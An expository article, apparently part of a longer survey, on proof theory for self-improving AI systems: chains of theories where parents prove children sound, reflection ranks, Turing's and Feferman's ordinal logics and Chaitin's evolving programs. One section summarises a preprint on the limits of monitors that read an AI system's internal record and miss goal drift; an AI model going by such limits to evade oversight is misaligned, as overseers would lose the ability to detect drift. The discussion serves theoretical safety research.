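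Suppose a program could simulate the world moment by moment. A mechanical check could then determine whether X has happened by a given moment, so "X never happens" is a Π₁ sentence. If a mechanical check can also determine whether the child takes b, then b → G is Π₁ too.

Peano arithmetic can prove that if a theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true. So if b → G is a Π₁ sentence and the child has proved it, a parent that has proved the child's theory consistent can rely on b → G without seeing the child's proof.

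This reasoning doesn't work for the goal that someone eventually presses a button. That is a Σ₁ sentence, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ₁ sentence. The theories in this chain are in fact sound, so a child's proof would be correct, but the parent can't prove this.

A deadline removes the difficulty because it lets the parent rely on the child's proof. Whether someone presses the button within 1,000 steps can be checked mechanically, and a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove a false answer to such a question.

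### Ordinals that stop falling

Each theory in Christiano and Fallenstein's endless chain is strictly weaker than the one before it. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π₁ sentence and Tₙ proves that every Π₁ theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ can't prove.

An ordinal measure of strength might seem to end such a chain. The usual measure is a theory's *proof-theoretic ordinal*. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) defines it as the smallest ordinal at least as large as the ordinal of every ordering that the theory proves well-founded, counting only orderings that a simple kind of program can compute. For Peano arithmetic it is ε₀. Peano arithmetic can prove that orderings for the ordinals below ε₀ are well-founded, but Gerhard Gentzen's proof of its consistency shows that it can't do this for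 ε₀ itself.

Let αₙ be the ordinal of Tₙ. Since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, αₙ is at least as large as αₙ₊₁. The ordinals can't fall infinitely often, so from some generation on they are all equal. The later theories continue to lose theorems, but the losses are too small to lower the ordinal.

Fallenstein conjectured that every αₙ is ε₀, the same as for Peano arithmetic, but had not checked. The conjecture is correct for the usual measure, once Peano arithmetic has variables for sets so that it can express well-foundedness. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that adding true Σ¹₁ sentences to a theory doesn't change its ordinal under this measure. A Σ¹₁ sentence has the form "there is a set of numbers for which some arithmetical condition holds". All ordinary sentences of arithmetic count as Σ¹₁. The extra axioms in the chain are true sentences of arithmetic,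 so they leave the ordinal at ε₀.

Lev Beklemishev's finer measure counts how many times one has to add consistency statements to a weak theory to reach the theory under study. Peano arithmetic still has ordinal ε₀, but adding the statement that it is consistent raises the ordinal to ε₀·2. Every theory in the chain proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so each αₙ is at least ε₀·2. The ordinals still have to stop falling eventually, for the same reason as before.

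### Where endless chains stop being possible

For goals without a deadline, a parent needs to trust its child on more than Π₁ sentences. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found how far this trust can go in an endless chain. Their results apply to theories that share certain basic axioms:

- **EA**, or elementary arithmetic, has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and allows induction only for conditions whose quantifiers all have bounds.
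- **BΣ₁** adds a principle about witnesses. If every number below some bound has a witness to a Σ₁ condition, then a single larger bound covers a witness for each of them.
- **ACA₀** is about sets of numbers as well as numbers, and has a set for every condition that quantifies only over numbers. It proves the same sentences of ordinary arithmetic as Peano arithmetic.

In each row of the table, every theory has the property in the first column and proves that the next theory has it too.

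| Property | Theory that all of them contain | Can the chain be endless? |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | Peano arithmetic | yes, and it can be computable |
| Σ₁-sound | EA | yes, and it can be computable |
| Σ₂-sound | BΣ₁ | not if a program can list the chain |
| Π¹₁-sound | ACA₀ | no |

Pakhomov and Walsh originally stated the Σ₂ result for EA, using a slightly non-standard definition of proof. With the ordinary definition, their argument needs BΣ₁.

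The Σ₂ result applies to AI systems that design their successors without outside input. If every system is a program that computes the next program, running the programs in turn lists the whole chain.

### How the Σ₁ chain continues forever

Pakhomov and Walsh built the endless chain for Σ₁-soundness by using a false axiom whose falsehood no Σ₁ sentence can reveal. Let IΣ₂ be Peano arithmetic with induction restricted to Σ₂ conditions. It proves no false Σ₁ sentence. But the *n*th theory in the chain is EA plus this axiom:

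some number *p* codes a proof in IΣ₂ of a false Σ₁ sentence, and the theory with *p* − *n* layers of Σ₁-soundness above EA is Σ₁-sound.

The layers work like those of P₁, P₂ and P₃, where each theory asserts the soundness of the one below, except that they cover only Σ₁ sentences. A parent approves its child in three steps:

1. The parent checks every proof in IΣ₂ with a code up to *n*. Any Σ₁ sentence that such a proof establishes is true, and the parent can confirm this by finding a witness. So *p* is greater than *n*, and at least one layer remains.
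2. The theory with *p* − *n* layers proves that the theory with one layer fewer is Σ₁-sound. Together with the facts about *p*, this implies the child's axiom.
3. By the parent's own axiom, the theory with *p* − *n* layers is Σ₁-sound. Adding the facts about *p* doesn't change this, so the child's theory is Σ₁-sound as well.

No ordinary number *p* satisfies the axiom, so the axiom can hold only in nonstandard models, where *p* is larger than every ordinary number. Subtracting 1 in each generation therefore never uses up the layers. The claim that IΣ₂ proves a false Σ₁ sentence is a false Σ₂ sentence, but Pakhomov and Walsh show that the theories prove no false Σ₁ sentences.

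Agents in this chain can leave pressing a button to their successors, and one of them will still press it. Suppose that agent *n* spends at most 2ⁿ steps looking for a proof in its theory that some later agent will press the button, and presses it if it finds none. Each theory proves that a later agent will press the button, by the same reasoning that led every agent to wait in the previous section. Because the searches are time-limited, this claim is a Σ₁ sentence. The theories are Σ₁-sound, so the claim is true and some agent presses the button. This happens because the proofs that would justify waiting eventually become too long to find within the time limit.

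The agents in the Procrastination Theorem have no time limit, so "a later agent presses" means that for some *m*, no number codes a certain proof in Tₘ. This is a Σ₂ sentence, so the same argument shows that a computable chain can't be endless if its theories are Σ₂-sound and each proves the next one Σ₂-sound.

### A theory that would prove its own consistency

Pakhomov and Walsh give a different proof that such chains end, which also covers chains that no program can list. They adapted it from a proof by Friedman about degrees of uncomputability. Like the argument about D, it shows that a theory asserting that an endless chain exists would prove its own consistency.

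The proof uses the fact that a theory is Π¹₁-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Σ¹₁ sentence. A theory inconsistent with a true Σ¹₁ sentence would prove that sentence's negation, which is a false Π¹₁ sentence.

Let DS be the sentence "there is an endless sequence of theories containing ACA₀ in which the first is Π¹₁-sound and each proves the next Π¹₁-sound". Now reason in ACA₀ plus DS:

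1. Take such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … and remove T₀. In the sequence that is left, each theory still proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. Let F be the sentence "there is a sequence of this kind that starts with T₁". F is true. It is also Σ¹₁, because a set of numbers can encode the whole sequence.
2. T₀ is Π¹₁-sound, so it is consistent with F.
3. T₀ proves that T₁ is Π¹₁-sound. T₀ plus F therefore proves that there is an endless sequence of the required kind whose first theory, T₁, is Π¹₁-sound. This is DS.
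4. T₀ contains ACA₀. So ACA₀ plus DS is part of the consistent theory T₀ plus F, and is therefore consistent.

ACA₀ plus DS has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. ACA₀ therefore refutes DS, and no endless chain of this kind exists.

For Σ₂-soundness, DS becomes the claim that some program lists an endless chain. After we remove T₀, we must preserve the claim that for every *n*, some number codes a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ₂-sound. This is a Π₂ sentence, meaning that it has the form "for every *n* there is an *m*" followed by a mechanical check. A theory is Σ₂-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence, so step 2 still works. But a Σ₁-sound theory might be inconsistent with a true Π₂ sentence, so the proof doesn't rule out the endless chain that Pakhomov and Walsh constructed for Σ₁-soundness.

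*Incompleteness and jump hierarchies* (2019) calls this method "well-foundedness via incompleteness" and applies it to degrees of uncomputability. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) uses it to show that β-models cannot form an endless sequence in which each contains the next. A β-model is a model of arithmetic with sets in which an ordering counts as well-founded exactly when it really is.

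### Reflection rank

Chains of Π¹₁-sound theories always end, so every Π¹₁-sound theory T that contains ACA₀ has an ordinal rank, called its *reflection rank*. This is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all such theories that T proves Π¹₁-sound.

ACA₀ has rank 0 because if it proved that any theory containing ACA₀ is Π¹₁-sound, it would also prove itself Π¹₁-sound, which it cannot do. ACA₀ plus the axiom that ACA₀ is Π¹₁-sound has rank 1. A parent whose theory has rank 5 can have at most five generations of descendants if each system proves the next one's theory Π¹₁-sound.

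Any theory with reflection rank α has a proof-theoretic ordinal of at least ε_α, where ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … are the solutions of ω^ε = ε in increasing order. The ordinal can be larger than ε_α, but adding α layers of Π¹₁-soundness to ACA₀ gives a theory with rank α and ordinal exactly ε_α.

A theory's rank equals its ordinal if the theory is Π¹₁-sound and contains ACA₀⁺. ACA₀⁺ provides more complicated sets than ACA₀ by adding the axiom that every set has an ω-th jump. The *jump* of a set X is the halting problem for programs that can consult X as an oracle. The ω-th jump of X collects into one set the results of taking the jump once, twice, and so on.

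This agrees with the formula ε_α. ACA₀⁺ proves that if an ordering with ordinal α is well-founded, so is the corresponding ordering for ε_α. Therefore, if a theory contains ACA₀⁺ and has proof-theoretic ordinal α, then ε_α = α.

Pakhomov and Walsh were trying to explain why the theories that mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength, even though endless descents exist. Every known endless descent uses theories that logicians built for the purpose, with self-reference or special conditions such as ψ(*n*). Nobody has a mathematical definition of a "natural" theory, so it isn't clear how to prove that natural theories never form an endless descent. An AI system could still give its child an artificial theory. Christiano and Fallenstein's theories, for example, are artificial but contain all of Peano arithmetic.

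### Why Alexander's chains end

Alexander's theorem is about what agents know of 𝒪, the smallest set that contains a program's code number whenever it contains everything the program lists. A number *n* belongs to the smallest such set exactly when it belongs to all of them. So "*n* is in 𝒪" means:

for every set X, if X contains each *m* for which Wₘ ⊆ X, then *n* is in X.

This begins with "for every set X", and all its other quantifiers range over numbers. It is therefore a Π¹₁ sentence.

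Suppose a parent and child both reason in theories that contain ACA₀, and the parent proves that the child's theory is Π¹₁-sound. The parent can then prove that every number the child's theory proves to be in 𝒪 is in 𝒪, and it can write a program that lists these numbers. ACA₀ also proves the rule for 𝒪 that Alexander's agents know, so his argument applies, and the parent's level is higher than the child's.

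Alexander's proof gives another reason why such chains must end. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) gives a similar proof for a stronger base theory, by showing that each parent's ordinal is larger than its child's. Alexander's agents don't have to know arithmetic with addition and multiplication, whereas the proof by Pakhomov and Walsh doesn't need ordinals.

In Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, each parent can prove only that its child is right about Π₁ sentences, so Alexander's argument doesn't show that the levels must fall.

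In computable cases, a condition weaker than total endorsement also rules out endless chains. If the theories contain enough arithmetic and a program can list them, the chain must end when each parent proves its child Σ₂-sound. Such a parent might be unable to tell whether any of its child's claims about 𝒪 are true.

### Chains that no program can list

The Σ₂ result leaves open what happens when no program can list the chain. In 2021, Walsh asked whether such a chain could be endless if it was *limit-recursive*. A sequence is limit-recursive if a program can guess each entry and revise its guess finitely many times before settling on the right answer, though it may never confirm that it has settled. These are exactly the sequences that a program could compute with an oracle for the halting problem.

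Łełyk and Walsh answered most of this question in December 2025. The answer depends on how the sequence identifies each theory:

- Suppose the sequence gives the code number of a program for each theory, and each parent proves that whatever program comes next lists a Σ₂-sound theory. Then no limit-recursive chain can be endless if the theories contain BΣ₁.
- Suppose instead that the sequence gives a condition for deciding which sentences are axioms of each theory. Then an endless limit-recursive chain exists. Its theories contain BΣ₂, which extends the principle about witnesses to Σ₂ conditions.

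The main results don't settle the case where a parent proves that a particular program lists a Σ₂-sound theory but can't prove that the sequence has a next entry.

The endless chain uses the same idea as Christiano and Fallenstein's. Let S be a suitable sound theory that is stronger than the ones in the chain. Leaving out a technical step that makes the sequence limit-recursive, the *n*th theory is the base theory plus the axiom "the next theory is Σ₂-sound", provided that the following condition holds:

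every Σ₂ sentence that has a proof in S with a code up to *n* is true.

If the condition fails, the *n*th theory is just the base theory. Since S is sound, the condition always holds, so every theory has the extra axiom.

Replacing Σ₂ with Σ₁ in the construction gives a computable chain of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ₁-sound. A parent can confirm the condition for its child by finding a witness for each Σ₁ sentence. Unlike Pakhomov and Walsh's original chain, this one needs no false axiom.

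With Σ₂, a program could still print the axioms of every theory, because every theory has its extra axiom. But a parent may be unable to prove that the condition holds for its child, and so may be unable to prove that the child has the extra axiom. It can prove that any theory that fits the description is Σ₂-sound without being able to prove that the program it has written for its child fits the description. If every parent could prove this about its child's program, the programs would form an endless computable chain of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out. So at least some parents must build a child whose program they can't prove Σ₂-sound.

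## Chains in which each system is stronger than the last

In Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, every parent can prove that its child is consistent, but every child is weaker than its parent. A chain that grows stronger is easy to define. Each parent adds the sentence Con(T) to its own theory T as an axiom and gives the child the result. The child can prove everything the parent can, and also that the parent is consistent, but the parent cannot prove that the child is consistent.

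### Adding consistency one generation at a time

Starting from Peano arithmetic, the first three steps are:

T₀ = Peano arithmetic

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)

T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

T₃ = T₂ + Con(T₂)

T₁ proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (T₀) will never succeed, which T₀ itself can't prove. T₂ proves the same about T₁, and T₃ about T₂. *Truth and Turing* gives the rationale for the rule, which is that accepting a theory seems to commit one to accepting that it is consistent, since nobody would work in Peano arithmetic while believing it inconsistent.

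If Peano arithmetic is sound, so are all its descendants. A sound theory is consistent, so the axiom that T₁ adds is true and T₁ is also sound. The same reasoning applies to T₂, T₃ and so on.

T₀ can't prove the conclusion of this reasoning. It can prove that any contradiction in T₀ would also be a contradiction in T₁. If T₀ also proved Con(T₁), it would therefore prove Con(T₀), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

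A consistent parent can have an inconsistent child. Let U be Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, ¬Con(PA). U is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency because it contains PA. If a parent reasons in U, the growth rule forms its child's theory by adding Con(U), which contradicts what U already proves. The child can therefore prove every statement.

The rule is safe if the parent's theory is Σ₁-sound. Such a theory doesn't prove the false Σ₁ sentence ¬Con(T), so adding Con(T) causes no contradiction. The child's theory is then Σ₁-sound too, so the chain can continue. T₀ can prove that if T₀ is Σ₁-sound, then T₁ is consistent, but it can't prove that T₀ is Σ₁-sound.

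John Myhill connected this kind of growth with self-reproducing machines in 1964. He showed that a machine can have an endless line of descendants, each of which proves theorems that its parent can't. One way to get such a line is to build machines that do two things:

1. Construct a machine of the same design whose theory is T + Con(T), where T is this machine's theory.
2. List the theorems of T.

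To build a stronger successor, a machine needs the same self-description that lets it copy itself, with one change to the copy. If machines are compared by the set of theorems they prove, every generation can be strictly better than the last.

### After all the finite generations

The next theory in the sequence, T_ω, has all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem of T_ω is a theorem of some Tₙ. T_ω is therefore consistent if every Tₙ is. It proves Con(Tₙ) for every particular *n*, but not Con(T_ω).

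T_ω has no immediate predecessor, but a parent can still build a system that reasons in it. A short program can list the axioms of all the finite generations, and a system that reasons in T₀ could give that program to its first child. The number of generations is therefore a poor measure of how far a chain has got. A chain that starts at T₀ might take a thousand generations to reach T₁,₀₀₀, or it might pass T₁,₀₀₀ in one generation by going straight to T_ω.

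The next step is T_ω + Con(T_ω). Con(T_ω) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it has to refer to T_ω through a program that lists its axioms. As Walsh points out, there are many such programs, and the definition of the sequence doesn't specify which one to use. Two programs may list the same axioms even though Peano arithmetic can't prove that they do. Adding the statement that the theory listed by the first program is consistent can then have different consequences from adding the same statement about the theory listed by the second.

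### Turing's ordinal logics

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing investigated how much mathematics such a sequence could cover if it continued through the infinite ordinals. He called the general construction an ordinal logic, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines as a uniform effective way of assigning a logic to each effective representation of an ordinal.

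Kleene's original notations, on which Alexander based 𝒪, suit this purpose. They come in three forms:

- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If *a* is a notation, suc(*a*) is a notation for the next ordinal.
- If program *e* turns the inputs 0, 1, 2, … into an increasing sequence of notations, each built up from the one before, then lim(*e*) is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

The theories follow the same pattern. T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T_suc(*a*) is T_*a* plus Con(T_*a*), and T_lim(*e*) combines the theories for all the notations that *e* produces. The definition also assigns theories to numbers that aren't valid notations, but those theories may be inconsistent.

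Turing hoped to use these theories to classify theorems by depth, with deeper theorems needing larger ordinals. His own results ruled out the simplest version of this idea.

Turing's completeness theorem says that for every true Π₁ sentence, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves the sentence. Π₁ sentences include Fermat's last theorem and the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. At first sight, if these are true, repeatedly adding consistency statements up to stage ω + 1 seems to be enough to prove them.

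### A notation that contains the answer

The proof puts the answer into the notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a modern version. Let φ be a sentence of the form "every number passes the check", and let *e* be this program:

1. Given an input *n*, check every number from 0 to *n*.
2. If they all pass, output the ordinary notation for *n*.
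3. Otherwise, output suc(lim(*e*)).

The recursion theorem lets the program refer to its own code number. If φ is true, the third line never applies and the program outputs notations for 0, 1, 2, …, so lim(*e*) denotes ω and suc(lim(*e*)) denotes ω + 1.

Now suppose φ is false. From some input onwards, *e* outputs suc(lim(*e*)), so T_lim(*e*) includes T_suc(lim(*e*)). One of the axioms of T_suc(lim(*e*)) is that T_lim(*e*) is consistent. T_lim(*e*) therefore proves its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent.

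Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves that if T_lim(*e*) is consistent, then φ is true. T_suc(lim(*e*)) has as an axiom that T_lim(*e*) is consistent, so it proves φ.

This proof does not use the infinitely many consistency statements below ω. The encyclopedia shows that adding one consistency statement is enough if the starting theory is described in an unusual way. Suppose a program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while checking whether φ's claim holds for 0, 1, 2, and so on. If the claim fails for some number, the program adds 0 = 1 to the list. When φ is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But the statement that its list is consistent implies φ, because a failure would put a contradiction on the list.

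So two parents can have the same theorems and follow the same growth rule, yet only one has a child that proves φ. The difference comes from how the parents' programs describe their axioms. To know that the odd program describes Peano arithmetic, one must already know that φ is true.

Turing wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would already be assuming that Fermat's theorem is true when they accepted the notation.

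He also showed that the difficulty isn't limited to one badly designed system. Suppose that a theory's theorems depended only on the ordinal and not on its notation, and that larger ordinals always gave more theorems. Then some sentence B would have a proof at ω^ω + 1 but not at any smaller ordinal. For any Π₂ sentence A, Turing could write a formula that stands for ω^ω + 1 if A is true and for a smaller ordinal if A is false. The theory for that formula would prove B exactly when A is true. A program could then list all the true Π₂ sentences by searching for proofs of B, but no such program can exist.

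Logicians who measure theories by ordinals have the same problem. According to Walsh, Georg Kreisel showed that one can prove any reasonable theory consistent by induction along a sufficiently strange description of ω. Conversely, Beklemishev showed that any computable ordinal, however large, has a description along which induction is too weak for such a proof.

### All the truths of arithmetic

Turing also wanted completeness for Π₂ sentences. He used a somewhat stronger growth rule, which added the consistency statement and sentences of the form □φ → φ for some φ. He expected this rule to be enough but couldn't prove it.

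Even if the rule adds □φ → φ for every sentence φ, the sequence doesn't prove every true Π₂ sentence. Suppose that T_*a* proves only consequences of Peano arithmetic and the true Π₁ sentences. If T_*a* doesn't prove φ, then "T_*a* has no proof of φ" is a true Π₁ sentence, and it implies □φ → φ. If T_*a* does prove φ, then φ is already one of these consequences, and so is □φ → φ. The next theory therefore also proves only such consequences. A program with a halting oracle could list all of them, but no such program can list all the true Π₂ sentences.

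In 1962, Solomon Feferman replaced this rule with *uniform reflection*, the kind of axiom that was added to P₁, P₂ and P₃ to state that the theory below is sound. Each such axiom covers a formula φ(*n*) for every *n* at once, so the argument from two possibilities no longer works. Feferman proved that with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some notation, and that notations for ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) are enough.

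His proof used the recursion theorem in increasingly entangled ways. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler one, with arbitrary computable orderings in place of Kleene's notations. Let φ be the true sentence to be proved. The proof has three parts:

1. There is a computable ordering L for which ACA₀ proves that φ is true exactly when L is well-founded.
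2. Peano arithmetic with induction along L proves the same arithmetical sentences as ACA₀ plus the statement that L is well-founded. It therefore proves φ.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, and then once more, gives a theory that proves every case of induction along L. This theory therefore proves φ too.

The first part depends on whether φ is true. Suppose φ says that for every *a* there is a *b* such that every *c* passes a check. If φ is false, there is a counterexample *a* for which every *b* has a *c* that fails. A program can try to write out such a counterexample as a list: first *a*, then a failing *c* for *b* = 0, then one for *b* = 1, and so on. At least one attempt can continue forever if φ is false, but every attempt eventually gets stuck if φ is true. L orders the unfinished attempts so that extending a list moves it downwards. L therefore has an infinite descent exactly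 when φ is false.

Pakhomov and colleagues also found how large the ordinals have to be. For true sentences with the three quantifiers in this example, ω + 1 is enough, and for five alternating quantifiers, ω² + 1 is enough. In general, ωⁿ + 1 is enough for 2*n* + 1 alternating quantifiers that start with "for every". This bound is sharp, because some true sentence with 2*n* quantifiers has no proof at any ordinal up to ωⁿ. With Kleene's notations, the upper bounds they prove are larger, ω² + 1 for three quantifiers and ω³ + 1 for five.

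These ordinals are all below ω^ω, which is small compared with ε₀, the proof-theoretic ordinal of Peano arithmetic. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore take Feferman's theorem to show that, when any notation is allowed, the smallest ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable doesn't measure the sentence's strength. With standard notations, the number of steps does reflect strength.

### Paths that remain incomplete

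Turing's and Feferman's theorems allow a different notation for every sentence. A chain of systems can't switch notations this way, because each generation has to build on the one before. The chain has to follow a *path*, which contains one notation for each computable ordinal, with every notation built from the earlier ones.

Feferman and Clifford Spector showed in 1962 that some paths through all the computable ordinals are incomplete. Even with uniform reflection at each step, there is a true Π₁ sentence that no theory along such a path proves.

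Their proof uses a number that isn't a notation but looks like one. "*a* is a notation" is a Π¹₁ condition, and no Σ¹₁ condition holds for exactly the same numbers. So if a Σ¹₁ condition holds for every notation, it also holds for some number that isn't a notation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consider the condition that the theories for *a* and everything below it are sound, and that no infinite descent below *a* belongs to a certain class of definable sequences. This is a Σ¹₁ condition, and every genuine notation meets it.
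2. Some number *a* that isn't a notation therefore meets it too. There is an infinite descent below *a*, but it is too complicated to belong to the class.
3. The genuine notations below *a* form a path through all the computable ordinals.
4. Every theory on this path is part of T_*a*, which is sound and has axioms that a program can list. By Gödel's theorem, T_*a* doesn't prove the true sentence Con(T_*a*), so no theory on the path proves it.

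Adding soundness axioms forever doesn't by itself make a chain complete, even if the chain passes every computable ordinal, because the result also depends on which notations the chain uses. Someone who already knew which sentences were true could do better by choosing successive notations to encode them.

### Recognising a valid notation

A system that has a notation can construct the corresponding theory mechanically, but there is no mechanical test for whether a number is a notation. Such a test would let a program list all the notations, and Turing showed that no program can do this, using the same kind of argument that applies to 𝒪.

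A parent that accepts an invalid notation can give its child an inconsistent theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program *e* whose first output is suc(lim(*e*)). The theory for lim(*e*) includes the theory for suc(lim(*e*)), which asserts that the theory for lim(*e*) is consistent. The theory for lim(*e*) therefore asserts its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent. If a parent accepted lim(*e*) as a notation, it would give its child a theory that proves every sentence.

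Turing divided the work between two human faculties. *Ingenuity* finds useful arrangements of steps within fixed rules. *Intuition* makes spontaneous judgements that don't come from conscious reasoning, such as recognising a valid notation. He assumed unlimited ingenuity, which a machine can replace by searching through all proofs. An ordinal logic then requires intuition for only one kind of judgement.

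A mechanical parent can still recognise some notations. It could accept only the standard notations for ordinals below ε₀, for instance, since a program can check whether a number is one of them. But the theories for these notations are all contained in a single theory whose axioms a program can list. Turing noted the same limitation when he considered using only the ordinals below one fixed notation.

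### Accepted premises in AI oversight

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a preprint from October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues apply Turing's distinction to the oversight of AI systems. They study whether a system still pursues the goal that people authorised, not whether it can design a successor. They define an *anchor* as a point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters an autonomous system.

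Li and colleagues start from the fact that AI models and the programs that monitor them are mechanical. In an ordinal logic, a mechanical rule produces the next theory, but it needs premises and a notation that someone has accepted. They compare this with a monitor that reads a system's internal record. In some cases the record can't show whether the system has drifted from its goal, so the monitor needs information from outside.

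The comparison is looser than it first appears. Their main result about monitors is that if two runs leave identical records, but the system has drifted in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. For example, a reference in a paper's bibliography looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so the monitor lacks a fact it needs. Someone who examines a notation has the complete program, which determines whether the notation is valid, but lacks a general method for working out the answer. A halting oracle would help with some questions about notations, but it wouldn't reveal whether a cited paper exists.

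Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system in a broad enough class, whether the system will keep its goal forever. This result is closer to Turing's, because both rule out a single method that works for a whole class of programs. As with the halting problem, developers could still build a system simple enough to verify.

Neither Turing's theorem nor these two results show that the outside judgement has to come from a person. Turing wrote that intuitive judgements are often correct but by no means always, and his proof doesn't imply that people can recognise every valid notation. The paper's conclusion that human judgement can't be eliminated depends on a further political and moral premise, that people or institutions should have the authority to set the goals of systems that serve them. That premise is reasonable, but the argument from ordinal logics supports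 only a more modest claim, that a system extending its own theory relies on premises its current rules can't justify.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

In *Proving Darwin* (2012), Gregory Chaitin described a chain that gets its outside help from a halting oracle. His model of evolution has a single organism, a program that prints one whole number and stops. Its fitness is the number it prints.

A mutation is also a program. It takes the text of the current organism as input and outputs a new organism, so it can rewrite the organism completely. Coin tosses determine its bits, so a particular *k*-bit mutation has probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the new organism stops and prints a larger number than the old one, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old organism stays.

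Chaitin measures progress with the *busy beaver* function. BB(*N*) is the largest number that any program of at most *N* bits prints before stopping. It eventually outgrows every computable function, so no fixed method for naming large numbers can keep up with it. He compares three ways of choosing mutations:

| Method | Trials needed to reach about BB(*N*) |
|---|---|
| Blind search, which ignores the current organism | about 2ᴺ |
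| Cumulative evolution by random mutations | between *N*² and *N*³ |
| Design, which chooses the mutations in a good order | about *N* |

In blind search, each trial produces a completely new program. Hitting on a particular program of *N* bits takes about 2ᴺ trials.

The other two results use the number Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. Running more and more programs for longer and longer gives better and better lower bounds on Ω. Let Ω(*m*) be the bound that this procedure reaches by stage *m*. For each *k*, there is a mutation M*ₖ* that turns an organism printing *m* into one that does the following:

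1. Calculate Ω(*m*) and add 2⁻ᵏ to it.
2. Continue the procedure until the lower bound on Ω reaches this total.
3. Print the number of the stage at which this happens.

If the total is below Ω, the new organism stops and prints a larger number than the old one did. If the total is above Ω, the new organism runs forever and does not replace the old one.

Suppose the designer tries M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on in order. After the trial of M*ₖ*, the current organism's bound is within 2⁻ᵏ of Ω, because a successful mutation raises the bound by 2⁻ᵏ and a mutation fails only if the gap was already smaller than that. After *N* trials, any program of fewer than *N* bits that would stop later would add more than 2⁻ᴺ to the bound, which is more than the remaining gap. All such programs that ever stop must therefore have stopped already. The organism's number is then about as large as BB(*N*), apart from a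 fixed adjustment to *N*.

Random evolution has to wait for the same mutations to occur by chance. The text of M*ₖ* is a fixed set of instructions plus the number *k*, which takes a little more than log₂ *k* bits to write, so the waiting time for M*ₖ* grows slightly faster than *k*. Adding the waiting times for *k* from 1 to *N* gives slightly more than *N*² trials. Other mutations that succeed in the meantime do no harm, because a larger number *m* always gives a bound at least as good.

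The designer in this comparison knows which mutations to try but not which will succeed. A designer who knew the first *N* binary digits of Ω could put them all into one mutation and reach about BB(*N*) in a single trial.

The model needs the halting oracle to reject organisms that would run forever. Without it, the process would wait forever on the first such organism. A time limit on each trial would avoid this but also remove the rapid growth, because a program could then work through every possible sequence of coin tosses for *t* trials and find the largest number that any of them produced. That maximum is a computable function of *t*, and BB eventually outgrows it. So the speed of Chaitin's evolution comes partly from selection and partly from the oracle's answers, which no computer could produce.

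### The ceiling on a closed chain

A chain that has no oracle or other outside source is subject to a limit on what all its generations together can know. Suppose that one program G generates the whole chain. Given *n*, it produces a program that lists everything the *n*th system knows. Suppose too that every system is truthful. Then the following program *p* collects all the notations that any of them knows:

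1. Set *s* to 1.
2. Use G to get the listing programs for the first *s* systems, and run each of them for *s* steps.
3. Print every number *n* for which one of them has listed the sentence O(*n*).
4. Add 1 to *s* and go back to step 2.

Every system gets more and more running time, so *p* eventually prints every notation that any of them knows. Because the systems are truthful, *p* prints only notations. This makes *p* itself a notation by the rule for 𝒪, and |*p*| is larger than the ordinal of every notation it prints, so no system in the chain can have a level above |*p*|.

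A single computable ordinal therefore limits every generation, but the chain can still improve. The levels could be ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, rising in every generation without ever reaching ω². The program that generates the systems already determines a ceiling, so no master agent has to hold them back deliberately, as one does in Alexander's example.

The same merging works for all the systems' theorems. A program can list them, and since they are true, their joint consequences form a sound theory U. U can't prove Con(U), so Con(U) is a true Π₁ sentence that no generation proves. For the chain T₀, T₁, T₂, … at the start of this section, U is T_ω. Each generation proves a new consistency statement, but none proves that T_ω is consistent.

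The systems must be truthful. One consistent system might prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and another that it is inconsistent, and merging their theorems would produce a contradiction. A false claim about 𝒪 could also put a number that isn't a notation on *p*'s list, in which case *p* might not be a notation either.

The ceiling can be high, because one true sentence about 𝒪 can raise the first system's level above any given computable ordinal. The argument requires G to include everything that affects later generations, so it doesn't apply when new data arrive from outside.

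T₀ could write *p*, the program that marks the chain's limit, if it had the text of G, and it could pass *p* on to all its descendants. But none of these systems can ever know that *p* is a notation. A system that knew this would have a level above |*p*|, which is impossible because *p* already includes everything the systems in the chain know.

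## Proofs and tests for accepting a better successor

A child that proves more theorems or names larger ordinals than its parent may be no better at the work its designers want done. Designers usually judge a new version by a score, such as the reward it earns or the number of tasks it solves, and adopt it only if it scores higher than the old one. But it is hard to know in advance how well a program will do over a whole lifetime of use. A parent can look for a proof that the new version is better, or run it on some tests and go by the results.

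### The Gödel machine

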